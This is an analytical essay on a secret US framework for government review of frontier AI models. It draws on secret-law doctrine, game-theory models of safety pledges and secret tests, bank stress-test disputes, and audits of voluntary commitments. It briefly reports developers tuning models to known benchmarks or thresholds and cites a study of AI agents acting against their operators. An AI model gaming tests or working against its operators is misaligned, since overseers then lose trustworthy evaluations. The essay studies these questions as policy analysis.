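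The law professor Dakota Rudesill, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, defines secret law more narrowly, as withheld "legal authorities that require compliance". A truly optional scheme would not meet this definition.

Fuller did not think general rules suited every task of government. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he treated "managerial direction" as a separate way of organising people. An agency that helps three companies test their software is doing something close to management, and requiring published rules for every technical meeting would be odd. The comparison with management is much less convincing when officials decide which hospitals or software firms get a powerful model weeks before everyone else.

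American courts have sometimes treated a government document as binding even though the government called it guidance. In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), electricity companies and industry groups challenged a document the Environmental Protection Agency had issued directing state officials to require more pollution monitoring in some factories' permits than existing standards did. The document carried a disclaimer that it was only guidance. A federal appeals court in Washington found it binding in practice, because the agency treated it as controlling and led states and companies to believe that permits would be invalid unless they complied with it. The court set the document aside because the agency had changed the rules without following the public procedure for changing them.

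A company could make a similar argument about the review framework, with GPT-5.6 as its main example, but it would face three difficulties. First, the environmental agency's statutory power over permits made its guidance hard to ignore, but officials running the AI review have no known statutory power to block a release except by turning to something like export controls. Second, the public rulemaking procedure exempts military and foreign affairs. Third, the judges in *Appalachian Power* could read the agency's guidance, whereas the review framework is undisclosed.

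In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court held that Rhode Island's informal pressure on book distributors was unconstitutional censorship. A state commission created to protect young people from unsuitable reading sent distributors lists of objectionable titles, thanked them in advance for their cooperation, and reminded them of its duty to recommend prosecutions for obscenity. Police officers then visited to ask how the distributors had responded. One distributor stopped selling the listed books and returned its unsold copies. The state said that the commission only gave advice and could not ban anything, but the Court reasoned that people do not lightly ignore "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution.

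The Court applied the same reasoning in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, had offered to go easy on an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices unanimously held that this conduct, if true, was coercion that the First Amendment forbids. They considered Vullo's power over the insurer, her wording, whether the insurer took it as a threat, and whether she had mentioned adverse consequences.

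These two cases show that a legal right to refuse does not settle whether officials coerced someone, but they do not show that anyone coerced OpenAI. Anthropic's shutdown demonstrated that the government has power over AI companies, but nobody has published a message that threatens a company for declining review. Both cases also concern speech, and courts have not settled whether releasing an AI model counts as speech. Secrecy makes a coercion claim harder to bring, because the evidence would be in private messages between officials and companies that want to stay on good terms with them.

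### Publication duties in American law

Fuller observed that the requirement to publish laws is easier to make a formal duty than most of his other requirements. A constitution can bar statutes from taking effect until the government prints them, but it can hardly require legislators to write clearly. The United States adopted a duty of this kind after an embarrassing case about oil.

A 1933 statute let President Roosevelt ban the interstate shipment of oil pumped in excess of state quotas. An oil industry code made under the same statute also made it an offence to exceed the quotas. A Texas refinery and an oil producer sued to stop officials from enforcing these rules. During the litigation, government lawyers discovered that an executive order had accidentally deleted the relevant paragraph of the code in September 1933. In *Panama Refining v. Ryan* (1935), the Supreme Court remarked that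 the people affected, the prosecutors and the courts "were alike ignorant of the alteration". The government then had no official gazette where anyone could have looked it up.

The Court struck down the shipping ban for a different reason: Congress had given the president no standard for deciding when to impose it. In July 1935, Congress passed the Federal Register Act, which created a daily gazette and required the government to print presidential orders and agency documents that have general applicability and legal effect. If officials fail to file a document for publication, it does not bind a person who had no actual knowledge of it.

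That duty probably does not cover the review framework, since the government can say that a voluntary document has no legal effect. The Freedom of Information Act of 1966 goes further by requiring agencies to publish certain material without waiting for a request, including statements of general policy and descriptions of their procedures. If an agency fails to publish required material, it cannot use that material against a person who lacked actual notice of it. A small company refused early access under an unpublished criterion might rely on this provision, but OpenAI could not, because officials have shown it the text.

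The Supreme Court explained the purpose of these duties in *NLRB v. Sears* (1975). Sears, Roebuck, a retailer in a labour dispute, wanted memos in which the National Labor Relations Board's chief lawyer had told regional offices whether to bring cases. The Court ordered the release of memos explaining why the board would not bring a case, since those decisions ended the matter, but allowed the board to withhold memos telling an office to go ahead, because they were preparation for a lawsuit. The Court reasoned that an agency's discussions before a decision deserve protection, but that the public is entitled to know the reasons behind a policy the agency has adopted, which are its "working law".

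This reasoning weakens the government's claim that the framework is a deliberative document, since companies have already gone through a review under it. The argument for releasing the draft executive order in the government's index is weaker, because legal advice in the draft might be exempt from disclosure. In 2014, a federal appeals court let the Justice Department withhold a legal opinion about the FBI's collection of telephone records because the FBI had not adopted the opinion as its own policy.

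The government has also claimed a privilege for presidential communications. In *Center for Effective Government v. State Department* (2013), a federal judge in Washington rejected that claim for an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid that had circulated widely within the government. The review framework has circulated even further, since private companies have seen it.

Neither of these decisions would defeat the claim that the framework is classified. The exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act apply to the duty to publish as well as to requests, so a properly classified policy need not be published or released on request. Goitein (2016), in *The New Era of Secret Law*, reviewed two decades of Federal Register entries and found that many intelligence agencies had used the national-security exceptions to exempt nearly all their substantive rules. American law therefore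 works fairly well against carelessness like that in the oil case, but much less well against an official who classifies a document on purpose.

### National security and secret law

Governments have always kept security matters secret, as defenders of the framework can fairly point out, and even Fuller allowed that officials may sometimes have to "bow to grim necessity" and conceal a law. But keeping an operation secret is different from keeping the rules for operations secret. Manes illustrates the difference with police work, where hardly anyone objects when a judge seals a particular search warrant, but people would find a secret law of searches intolerable. In an AI review, the test items and any flaws that examiners find resemble the warrant, while the threshold, the time limit and the criteria for partners resemble the law of searches.

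Goitein also argues that officials should rarely need to withhold general rules, because such rules do not contain the names, dates, targets and sources that make an operation sensitive. Legal opinions often mix rules with sensitive facts, but drafters can separate the two if they know they will have to publish. This is a fair criticism of the claim that officials cannot release a single sentence of a seven-page framework. A capability threshold is a more awkward case, however, because publishing the rule would also give a clue to what the government fears.

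The historical claim is also weaker than it sounds. According to Goitein, the United States had no tradition of deliberately secret law before the Second World War, and the practice grew after the attacks of September 2001. She found that the government made 807 secret agreements with other countries between 2004 and 2014, 42 per cent of all its international agreements in that period. Rudesill (2015), in *Coming to Terms with Secret Law*, found secret law in all three branches of government, including classified additions to congressional reports. The review framework therefore has recent parallels, but Goitein and Rudesill regard them as a problem rather than a precedent.

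Their best example is Section 215 of the Patriot Act. The published text let the government obtain records relevant to a terrorism or foreign intelligence investigation. From 2006, a secret court interpreted this to allow the collection of nearly all Americans' telephone records. Manes recounts that a few senators who knew about the interpretation could warn the public only through vague hypotheticals. In December 2012, the Senate voted 54 to 37 against an amendment on disclosing such rulings. After Edward Snowden leaked details of the programme in 2013, Congress passed similar reforms with support from both parties, and an appeals court ruled that the programme had been illegal.

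The example is good evidence that publicity can change what legislators and judges do, but the comparison with AI has limits. The surveillance affected millions of people who had not agreed to it, while the review deals with a few companies that have at least formally consented. Publishing the secret court's rulings would also have revealed a secret programme. Manes treats this as the main justification for secret law, but it hardly applies to the review, whose existence the White House announced.

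Manes lists three other justifications for secrecy. The first is that people who know a rule can find ways around it. This is a serious concern for AI, since a developer might tune a model to stay just under a known threshold. The second is that secrecy protects officials' private deliberations, which matters less once the deliberations are over. The third is that secrecy shields a programme from misguided public opinion, which is hard to reconcile with democratic government.

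Manes considers some secret law worse than others, depending on its effects on outsiders, its novelty, how much detail the public has, how long the secrecy lasts, and how many people share the secret. The framework does badly on the first two because it helps determine who can use important technology and has no close precedent. It also does badly on duration, since nobody has announced when the secrecy will end. It does better on the remaining two because the June order gives the public an outline, the framework's existence is public knowledge, and several companies have read it. By these measures it is a less serious case than the surveillance rulings, and the government could easily make it less serious still by releasing the criteria and setting a date for releasing the rest.

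Rudesill proposed compromises of this kind in a brief for the Scholars Strategy Network (2016). He recommended that the government announce when it issues a secret legal opinion, let Congress see all secret law, and have secret laws expire or become public after a period such as four years. The first two ideas would suit the review framework well. Four years would be far too long, because the models the framework covered in 2026 would be obsolete by then.

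### Discretion and premature rules

A different defence is that officials need discretion while they learn. Frontier models change within months, so a rule that seems sensible now may soon be useless. Kenneth Culp Davis, a scholar of administrative law, took this kind of concern seriously in *Discretionary Justice* (1969). He thought it absurd to suppose that a modern government could do without discretion, and he valued it for letting officials fit decisions to the circumstances.

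Davis wanted governments to remove unnecessary discretion and to confine, structure and check the rest. Confining discretion means setting outer limits on what officials may decide. Structuring it means controlling how they decide within those limits, chiefly through open policies, rules, findings, reasons and precedents. Checking it means having someone else review their decisions. Davis thought the best amount of control was sometimes less than the maximum.

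The June order does some of this. It confines officials by limiting their exclusive access to 30 days and ruling out a mandatory licence. It provides a modest check by requiring the NSA's director to consult other officials before deciding that a model qualifies. The framework may also contain plenty of structure, but the public cannot see it, and Davis's method relies on openness, which lets people compare one decision with another.

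Officials who are not ready to write a precise rule could publish a standard for covered frontier models without choosing a test score. Legal systems often use standards, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, in place of rules such as a numerical speed limit. Davis suggested an even less demanding option, in which the agency publishes hypothetical cases and says how it would decide them. For example, officials could say whether a company needs a new review after further training an approved model, or whether a model qualifies if it can find software flaws but cannot exploit them.

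This answer has drawbacks. A standard leaves companies guessing how officials will apply it, and the economist Friedrich Hayek blamed vague legal formulas for the decline of the rule of law. An agency that publishes a hypothetical may also be embarrassed to change its mind. Davis complained that agencies tend to put off making rules even when they know enough to write them, and publishing a few examples could give them an excuse to delay longer.

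The case for waiting is much stronger for capability thresholds than for procedure. De Mooy proposed that every review should end in one of five fixed outcomes: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a delay of fixed length for more evidence, or a restriction under a named legal power. If officials missed the deadline, the company could release the model. Officials could adopt these rules without knowing what models will be able to do next year. The default is debatable, since an understaffed agency could miss the deadline and let a dangerous model onto the market, but officials can debate that now as well as later.

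Emergencies are harder to plan for. A government can make its behaviour more predictable by writing emergency powers in advance, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that weaker safeguards may spread to ordinary times. Even so, with a published procedure, Anthropic could have known in June what evidence officials would give it and how it could get the restriction lifted.

### Companies outside the room

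In *The Rule of Law and Equality*, Gowder argues that officials should follow public, pre-existing rules that draw no irrelevant distinctions between people. By that standard, the August meeting is objectionable because the invited companies can now design and schedule their products around a definition that their competitors have not seen.

It was reasonable for the government to share the testing procedure only with the companies that needed to know, since only a handful build frontier models. That does not explain the secrecy about trusted partners, which can be any organisations with a use for early access. De Mooy put their number at roughly 100 in early August. A security firm on the list can offer its customers protection that a rival off the list cannot match, even if the rival is better at the work. Publishing the criteria would at least let the rival apply, although the largest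 companies would still have more lawyers and better contacts.

Fuller's list barely covers how an official should treat a particular applicant. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that it needs a matching list of procedural principles, which typically include an impartial hearing, a chance to answer the evidence, and reasons for the decision. Similarly, De Mooy wants AI developers to receive a written explanation of each decision, with narrow redactions for national security, and to be able to appeal to another part of the government. In *Bantam Books*, the Supreme Court criticized the book commission partly because it offered no hearing before listing a title.

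Classified evidence makes this difficult but not impossible. For years, the government would not tell people whether they were on the No-Fly List or why. In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), a federal judge in Oregon held that this denied a group of Americans due process, and suggested that officials could give them unclassified summaries or show the evidence to lawyers with security clearances. The government then began telling Americans on the list that they were on it and, where it could, why. An AI company would have a weaker constitutional claim than a traveller barred from flying, because nobody has an established right to become a trusted partner. An appeal may also take longer than the 30-day review, and a company that expects to need officials' goodwill again next year may not want to bring one.

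Legislators and judges have trouble controlling what they cannot read. Protect Democracy told the court that a state legislature was about to vote on AI standards its members had written without seeing the federal framework, so they could not know whether the two would conflict. According to De Mooy, the administration reportedly told the Commerce Department's testing centre to stop publishing its assessments of models, which removed another source legislators might have used. Officials could brief members of Congress in private, but Manes found that this works poorly. Members who read classified material cannot hold public hearings about it or discuss it freely with expert staff, and they gain little credit for fixing a problem voters don't know about.

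Courts also cannot act until someone brings a case. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers and journalists who brought it could not prove that the government had intercepted their communications. A software firm that suspected that officials had unfairly rejected it as a partner could have a similar problem if it never learned that its name was on a customer list.

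Secrecy also invites suspicion of favouritism. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* that people could attribute an approval to political connections and a refusal to political hostility. Officials who had acted fairly would find that hard to prove. Londoño accepted that some details should stay classified, but thought narrow restrictions would protect them.

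Published rules can still be vague, companies can capture the people who write them, and officials can ignore them. In *Appalachian Power*, the judges complained that agencies publish broad and ambiguous regulations and then make the real rules in guidance documents. Anyone could read Section 215, but its text misled the public about what the government was doing. Publishing the framework would therefore be of limited use if officials worked from unpublished interpretations.

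Defenders of published rules usually reply that people can see and correct the rules' faults. This is true of vagueness, which any reader can point out, but less true of capture, because large companies can lobby over public rules as well as private ones and often know more about the technology than officials do. Publication shows outsiders what the companies obtained, but it may not show how they obtained it. Outsiders can prove that officials ignored a published rule only if the government also publishes its decisions and reasons.

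Most of these arguments support publishing the rules but don't require a statute. The White House could immediately release the framework, explain its decisions and create an appeals process, which would address many of the complaints about secrecy. But it could withdraw these measures just as quickly, and a company that lost an appeal under a voluntary policy might have no further recourse, whereas Congress could give it a right to go to court. These are the best reasons to prefer legislation to a well-run published scheme, though they mainly support legislation that binds the government. Whether the law should also require companies to submit their models for review depends on whether they keep their promises without it.

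## Formal models of pledges, tests and secrecy

A company will keep a safety promise without a law if breaking it would leave the company worse off than keeping it. Game theorists model such choices by specifying what each player can do and how much they value each outcome, then working out how self-interested players would behave. These models show what conditions a voluntary scheme needs, but they cannot predict what OpenAI or Google will do. Economists have used similar methods to work out when an examiner should keep a test secret.

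### The race between developers

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two developers racing to dominate a market with a new AI system. In each round, a developer either takes safety precautions or skips them. Precautions cost money and slow the developer down. The first to finish wins a large prize, but if it skipped precautions, it may suffer a disaster and lose everything it gained.

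In the paper's main calculations, the race is 100 steps long, the prize is worth 10,000, precautions cost 1 per round, and skipping them makes a developer 1.5 times as fast. Each round, the developers also share a market worth 4 in proportion to their speed. If the chance of disaster is 50 per cent, a developer's average payoff per round is as follows.

| | Rival takes precautions | Rival skips precautions |
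|---|---|---|
| Developer takes precautions | 51.0 | 0.6 |
| Developer skips precautions | 76.2 | 38.5 |

Each developer does better by skipping precautions, whatever its rival does. Both therefore skip them and get a payoff of 38.5 each, although each would have got 51 if both had taken precautions.

This conflict arises only in a middle range of risks. If *s* is the speed of a developer that skips precautions, relative to a careful one, the range runs from 1 − 1/*s* to 1 − 1/(3*s*), or from about 33 to 78 per cent when *s* is 1.5. Below that range, the two developers are jointly better off taking the risk. Above it, they tend to settle on safety, although each still needs some confidence that the other will be careful. At a 90 per cent risk, for example, a developer facing a reckless rival gets a payoff of 0.6 by being careful and 7.7 by being reckless, because the careful developer is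 sure to lose the race.

Han and colleagues then let the developers promise each other to take precautions, and the promise takes effect only if both make it. A developer that openly refuses can skip precautions without punishment. One that promises and then skips them can be slowed down as punishment, either by its rival, which also slows itself by retaliating, or by an outside institution.

The paper models how behaviour evolves among 100 developers that tend to copy whoever is doing best. At low risk, most openly refuse to promise and race ahead. At moderate risk, most promise, keep their word and punish cheats. At high risk, most take precautions without promising anything. A blanket penalty for skipping precautions does worse at low risk, because it discourages risks that are worth taking. This is the paper's main argument for pledges, since regulators often cannot tell how dangerous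 a new technology is.

The result depends on punishment that slows the cheat a lot and the punisher little. When retaliation slows both equally, some developers still make promises they do not intend to keep. They have a strong motive, because a cheat that escapes punishment gets 76.2 while its careful rival gets 0.6.

These pledges are voluntary in a narrower sense than the American ones, because a developer can refuse to make a pledge but is penalized for breaking one. Han and colleagues suggest using legal contracts to enforce the pledges. The Accord has no penalties, which are what make developers keep their promises in the model.

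Everyone in the model also knows who has promised, and nobody mistakes a careful developer for a cheat. The review framework makes this hard to know, because neither the companies nor the government has to reveal who takes part. Han and colleagues suggest that developers could punish a cheat by damaging its public reputation, but customers and rivals would have to know about both the promise and the breach. Officials could still punish a company privately, but if they went easy on a favoured developer, its rivals might never find out.

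Two simplifications bias the model towards risk-taking. In the model, a disaster harms only the developer that caused it, so the calculations leave out anyone else whom a biological weapon or a cyberattack might hurt. Including them would widen the range of risks for which precautions are worth enforcing and make it harder to defend letting a developer refuse. The developers also learn by copying successful rivals over many races, whereas a real catastrophe could happen before anyone had learned to avoid it.

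### When a secret test works

A promise to submit models for testing is of little use if the tests do not make the models safer. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) compares school exams with the policing of speeding. Police cannot watch a whole road. If they hide, drivers who speed face a small chance of a fine everywhere, whereas if they announce where they are, drivers face a near-certain fine on one stretch and none elsewhere. Hiding is better when the fine is large enough for that small chance to slow drivers down along the whole road. When the fine is smaller, drivers ignore hidden police, and an announcement at least slows them down on one stretch. For the same reason, Lazear thought that teachers should announce exactly what a test requires when pupils find learning hard.

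Suppose a frontier model has ten hazards, such as a readiness to write a particular kind of attack code. Fixing each hazard costs the developer 1, and the developer pays a penalty for each unfixed hazard that examiners find. The examiners have time to test for two hazards. If they secretly choose the two at random, each hazard has a one-in-five chance of being tested.

| Penalty per hazard found | Expected penalty per hazard under secrecy | Fixes under secrecy | Fixes if examiners announce the two |
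|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 10 | 2 |

With a penalty of 4, the developer loses an average of 0.8 for each hazard it leaves unfixed, which is less than the repair cost of 1, so it fixes nothing unless the examiners tell it what they will test. If the tests are secret, the developer fixes all ten hazards once the penalty exceeds 5, because the average loss is then more than the cost of a repair. With a penalty of 6, for example, the average loss is 1.2.

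Examiners can also secure more fixes by testing for more hazards or by announcing part of the list. If they could test for three hazards, a penalty of 4 would give an expected loss of 1.2 under secrecy and secure all ten fixes. If they instead announce that they will test for two of seven named hazards, the expected loss on each is 4 × 2/7, or about 1.14, and the developer fixes all seven. With that penalty and only two tests, partial disclosure secures more fixes than either complete secrecy or complete disclosure. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005) reached a related result in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns*, where occasional periods of heavy police surveillance can be part of the best strategy for reducing crime.

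The case with no penalty is a problem for the review framework, because the June order sets no penalty for a bad result. The tests may still help by giving a developer information, since it may fix whatever examiners find to avoid being sued or causing a disaster. But secrecy will lead a developer to fix untested hazards only if it expects a bad result to harm it. The shutdown of Anthropic's models may have made developers somewhat afraid of this, though outsiders cannot tell whether a bad result in the review would lead to anything similar.

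Lazear's argument is about which items examiners test, and it assumes that people know the standard, as drivers know the speed limit. The developer in the example knows the ten hazards, the penalty and what counts as a repair. Hiding the standard can undo the benefit of hiding which items will be tested. Suppose the penalty is 6, but the developer has not seen the standard and thinks the examiners will choose from twenty hazards. It expects to lose only 0.6 for each hazard it leaves unfixed, so it fixes none. A more nervous developer might waste money fixing hazards that the government does not care about.

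Secrecy prevents a developer from preparing only for the test only if that developer does not know what the test will cover. Officials went through the review framework with the largest developers and withheld it from nearly everyone else. If the framework contains anything that would help a company game the tests, the largest developers, which have the most to gain, have already read it.

### The dispute over bank stress tests

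A developer usually knows its model better than government examiners do, and a good test should make it act on that knowledge. Leitner and Williams (2020) analysed the same problem in banking in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*. In their model, a bank chooses between a safe investment and a risky one. The bank knows how the risky investment would perform in a crisis, while the regulator has only an imperfect estimate. The bank always prefers the risky investment because it would not bear the full cost to society if that investment failed. It passes the test if the regulator's estimate is above a pass mark. A bank that fails the test must switch to the safe investment and also suffers a cost, such as a fall in its share price.

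If the regulator reveals the estimate in advance, the bank takes the risk whenever it knows it will pass, even if it knows the estimate is too optimistic. If the regulator keeps the estimate secret, the bank has to rely on its own knowledge. If the risky investment would earn the bank 1 and failing the test would cost it 3, the bank takes the risk only if it sees at least a 75 per cent chance of passing. It is more likely to see such a chance when the investment is sound. But a bank worried about failing may turn down investments that would have been good for society.

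Leitner and Williams proved that complete secrecy beats complete disclosure if the regulator can set the pass mark freely, because it can make the test easier when banks become too cautious. This is probably the best formal argument for undisclosed testing. The result requires the regulator to commit publicly to the pass mark and the bank to know it before investing, so even the secret test has a published standard. If very different banks face the same pass mark, full disclosure can be better than secrecy. Partial disclosure sometimes beats both, for example when banks have a large appetite for risk (Leitner and Williams 2023).

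Releasing an AI model without further safeguards is like the risky investment. Secret tests could lead a developer to act on what it knows about the model's dangers, when it might otherwise tune the model to a benchmark. Again, this works only if failing has serious consequences. The condition about different banks also matters, because the developers that might one day need a review range from OpenAI to small open-source groups.

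Regulators and banks have argued about this in practice. Since 2009, the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, has tested large banks by projecting how much each would lose in a hypothetical severe recession. Since 2020, the results have helped determine how much capital (shareholders' money that can absorb losses) each bank must hold. The Fed published the recession scenario and each bank's results. From 2019 it also revealed some of its equations and showed how its models treated hypothetical loans, but it kept the complete models secret.

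Bank trade associations sued the Fed in December 2024, arguing that it should publish its proposed stress test models and scenarios for public comment. The Fed announced that month that it would do so. In May 2025, the two sides asked the court to pause the case, according to Law360's *Bank Policy Institute et al v. Board of Governors*. That October, the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) proposed publishing full documentation of the models every year and taking comments on each year's scenario and on any material change to a model. The Fed argued that banks would plan better, and might lend more, if they understood their capital requirements. Miran (2025), a member of the Fed's board, supported the plan in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* and expected public comment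 to improve the rules.

Michael Barr, another member of the board, disagreed in a speech, *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025). He compared full disclosure to "handing out the questions to the test in advance". His best example of gaming comes from the late 2010s, when some banks bought cheap, short-term financial protection against a deep recession much like the one in the test. This reduced their projected losses by billions of dollars. But the protection would have become far too expensive to renew once a real recession began, so the banks were hardly any safer.

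The example supports Barr's claim that banks will game a test if they can. But the banks did this while the Fed's models were still largely secret, so secrecy did not prevent it. The Fed had also published guidance on its scenarios since 2013, so banks could easily guess that the test would involve a severe recession. Supervisors eventually dealt with the problem by examining what the banks were doing.

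Barr (2025) dissented from the October proposal and raised other objections that would apply to AI. Banks will complain about models that are too strict and keep quiet about those that are too lenient, so the comment process could gradually weaken the test. Public review also slows down changes, and the Fed cannot take back details it has published. Barr said in his speech that official stress tests of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had become formulaic before the 2008 financial crisis and missed the growing danger. AI developers would have the same reason to lobby for lenient tests, and their products change faster than mortgages do. Keeping the process private does not prevent one-sided comments, however. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commented on a draft of the review framework when nobody outside could argue for a stricter one.

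Some evidence of delay soon appeared. In February 2026, the Federal Reserve (2026) kept banks' existing capital requirements in place until 2027 so it could first consider comments on the models. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, objected that this froze the requirements at outdated levels.

The Fed finalised the changes on September 30, 2026, by a vote of 6 to 1 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Starting in 2028, it will also average each bank's results over two years. According to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*, the Fed expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing the total. The banks dropped their lawsuit on December 3 (Hill, 2026, *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*). Nobody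 yet knows whether publication will make gaming worse, because the first test under the new rules is in 2027.

Barr wanted to keep the complete models secret, but he supported publishing each bank's results, and banks already knew the procedure and the capital they had to hold. The review framework withholds far more, so his position supports the White House less than it may seem. Barr also suggested separating the stress test from binding capital requirements, which he thought would remove the legal reason for publishing the models. By the same reasoning, officials could keep AI tests confidential if they used them only to learn about a model, but they would have a weaker case for secrecy if the results decided when a company could release the model.

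### What a government could publish

The arguments for secrecy apply to some parts of an AI review much more than to others.

| Information | What to do with it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Publish a broad version, and withhold exact scores if necessary | Developers need to know whether to expect a review |
| Procedure and deadlines | Publish | Knowing them does not help a dangerous model pass |
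| Test items | Withhold, and replace them regularly | Developers could train a model on them |
| Results | Publish the outcome and how long the review took | Customers and rivals can respond to them |
| Technical vulnerabilities | Withhold until the developer fixes them | Attackers could use them immediately |

Published results and secret test items work well together. If the public learns that a model failed, its developer may lose customers, and that loss can serve as the penalty on which secret testing depends. In the example with ten hazards, raising the expected cost of a failure from 4 to 6 moves the developer from fixing none of them to fixing all ten. Publishing the results would also help developers see whether their rivals were keeping a shared promise, the kind of knowledge Han and colleagues assume.

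Publishing test results can also do harm. In *Stress tests and information disclosure*, Goldstein and Leitner (2018) showed that disclosure can prevent banks from sharing risks with one another, because others will not want to insure a bank they know is weak. They also found that banks sometimes cannot share risks without some disclosure. AI developers do not depend on one another in this way, so these findings are only loosely relevant. A more direct worry is that a detailed report of how a model failed could show attackers what to try. To avoid this, officials could announce that they had restricted a model because of its hacking ability but withhold the method that exposed the problem.

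The timing of disclosure should be more flexible for vulnerabilities. Once a developer has fixed a jailbreak, publishing it can help other developers protect their models. But if a model's weights are already public, nobody can fix every copy, so officials may have to keep the details secret for much longer.

De Mooy proposes a similar division, modelled on the export rules for encryption and computer chips. She would have officials publish a simple screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review. Officials would also publish yearly figures on how many models they reviewed, how long they took and what they decided, and would promptly announce any restriction and the reason for it. If they failed to report, they would have to notify Congress or an inspector general, and after repeated failures the programme could expire unless Congress renewed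 it.

De Mooy also suggests letting companies say publicly that a model has completed the review. This could put pressure on developers to take part even though the scheme is voluntary, since those that could not make the claim might lose business to those that could. The arrangement would work better if customers knew what the review involved. Otherwise, they might take the claim as proof that a model was safe when examiners had tested only its hacking ability.

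The threshold is the hardest item to classify, because publishing it may reveal what the government can detect and what it fears. If officials announced that reviews began once a model could find a certain kind of software flaw, a foreign intelligence service might guess that American examiners could not reliably measure anything subtler. It might also infer from a published limit on encryption which codes American agencies could break. The news outlet Semafor made a broader case for secrecy, arguing that the review's real use is to give the government a head start on new capabilities. The government would want to keep some of these private anyway, because they could be valuable for attacking or defending computer systems.

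This objection is strongest against publishing an exact score on a named benchmark, and weaker against a broad description, such as a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software without human help. AI companies already discuss such abilities in public, so an adversary would learn little if the government did too. A limit on computing power would reveal even less about the government's tests, because it is based on how a company trained a model rather than what the model can do. De Mooy warns that such a limit misses some dangerous models, partly because more efficient methods can produce the same ability with less computing power. She would therefore use it only to decide which models need a closer look.

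Officials could also set the public screen well below the secret threshold. Any developer whose model crossed the screen would know to ask for a short initial test, and classified benchmarks would then determine whether the model needed the full review. An adversary would learn the level of the screen but not the secret threshold. Some harmless models would undergo unnecessary tests, which might burden small developers.

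Even if the government rejected all these options, it could still black out the benchmarks and the capability threshold, which Protect Democracy did not request, and publish the rest of the procedure, including the deadlines and the criteria for choosing trusted partners.

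## Audits of AI companies' voluntary promises

Voluntary commitments have practical advantages over legislation. The White House obtained its first set in July 2023, and three years later Congress was still considering bills. Companies can revise a voluntary practice as soon as they learn more, which matters while researchers are still working out how to test for the worst dangers. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) add in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that companies can try different ways of meeting the same commitment, use one approach in several countries, and pursue goals other than limiting their legal risk. Legislators can then copy what works, as California did when it wrote safety frameworks into law.

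Companies that cooperate voluntarily may also share information they would keep from a regulator. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave evaluators internal models and private data, although no law required them to. The study examined the risk that AI agents working inside the companies might act against their operators. If METR had been able to fine the companies for what it found, their lawyers would probably have let it see less. But an inspector with legal powers can demand records from a company that would rather not take part.

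Companies also sometimes make real sacrifices. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, and that the delay probably used up a good part of a several-month lead. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced this defence in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* and agreed that Anthropic's safety decisions had required large sacrifices, but thought that other considerations had left the company little choice in several cases. Delaying a worrying release is also easier for a company than keeping an old promise it has come to regret.

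### The 2023 White House commitments

Wang and colleagues made the most thorough check of the 2023 promises, covering all 16 companies that signed: the original seven, eight more that joined in September 2023, and Apple, which joined in July 2024. Because the White House had worded its eight commitments loosely, the researchers divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the original wording. For example, the commitment to protect model weights became three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which employees have access.

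A company earned a point for an indicator only if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. The researchers gathered documents published up to the end of 2024, partly with an AI search tool, and ignored leaks and press reports. If an indicator concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship model. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363, or about 76 per cent. The whole team discussed the rest.

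| Company | Overall score (%) | Points for protecting weights (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83 | 2 |
| Anthropic | 80 | 2 |
| Google | 77 | 1 |
| Microsoft | 73 | 2 |
| Amazon | 67 | 1 |
| Meta | 67 | 0 |
| IBM | 53 | 0 |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50 | 0 |
| Adobe | 37 or 50 | 0 |
| Cohere | 43 | 0 |
| Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37 | 0 |
| Apple | 13 | 0 |

The average score was 53 per cent. The study's text lists Adobe's score as 37 per cent, but the reported average for the companies that joined in September 2023 is correct only if Adobe scored 50 per cent.

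The companies that build the most capable models did best. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier developers, averaged 74 per cent, while the other ten companies averaged 41. The original seven signatories averaged 69 per cent, compared with 45 for the eight that joined in September 2023. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspected that the promises suited the original signatories' business better.

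Companies scored well on promises that required little of them. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps to advertise them. The highest average, 92 per cent, was for watermarking and similar ways of identifying AI-generated sound and images, but half the companies received credit without making models that produce either. The other eight still averaged 84 per cent.

The companies did much worse on promises that would let outsiders find problems. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had attacked their own models to look for every kind of danger on the White House's list, and only those two had agreements to share private information with the government. Eight companies scored zero on encouraging outsiders to report flaws. This is surprising because a company that offers rewards for finding flaws has good reason to advertise the rewards.

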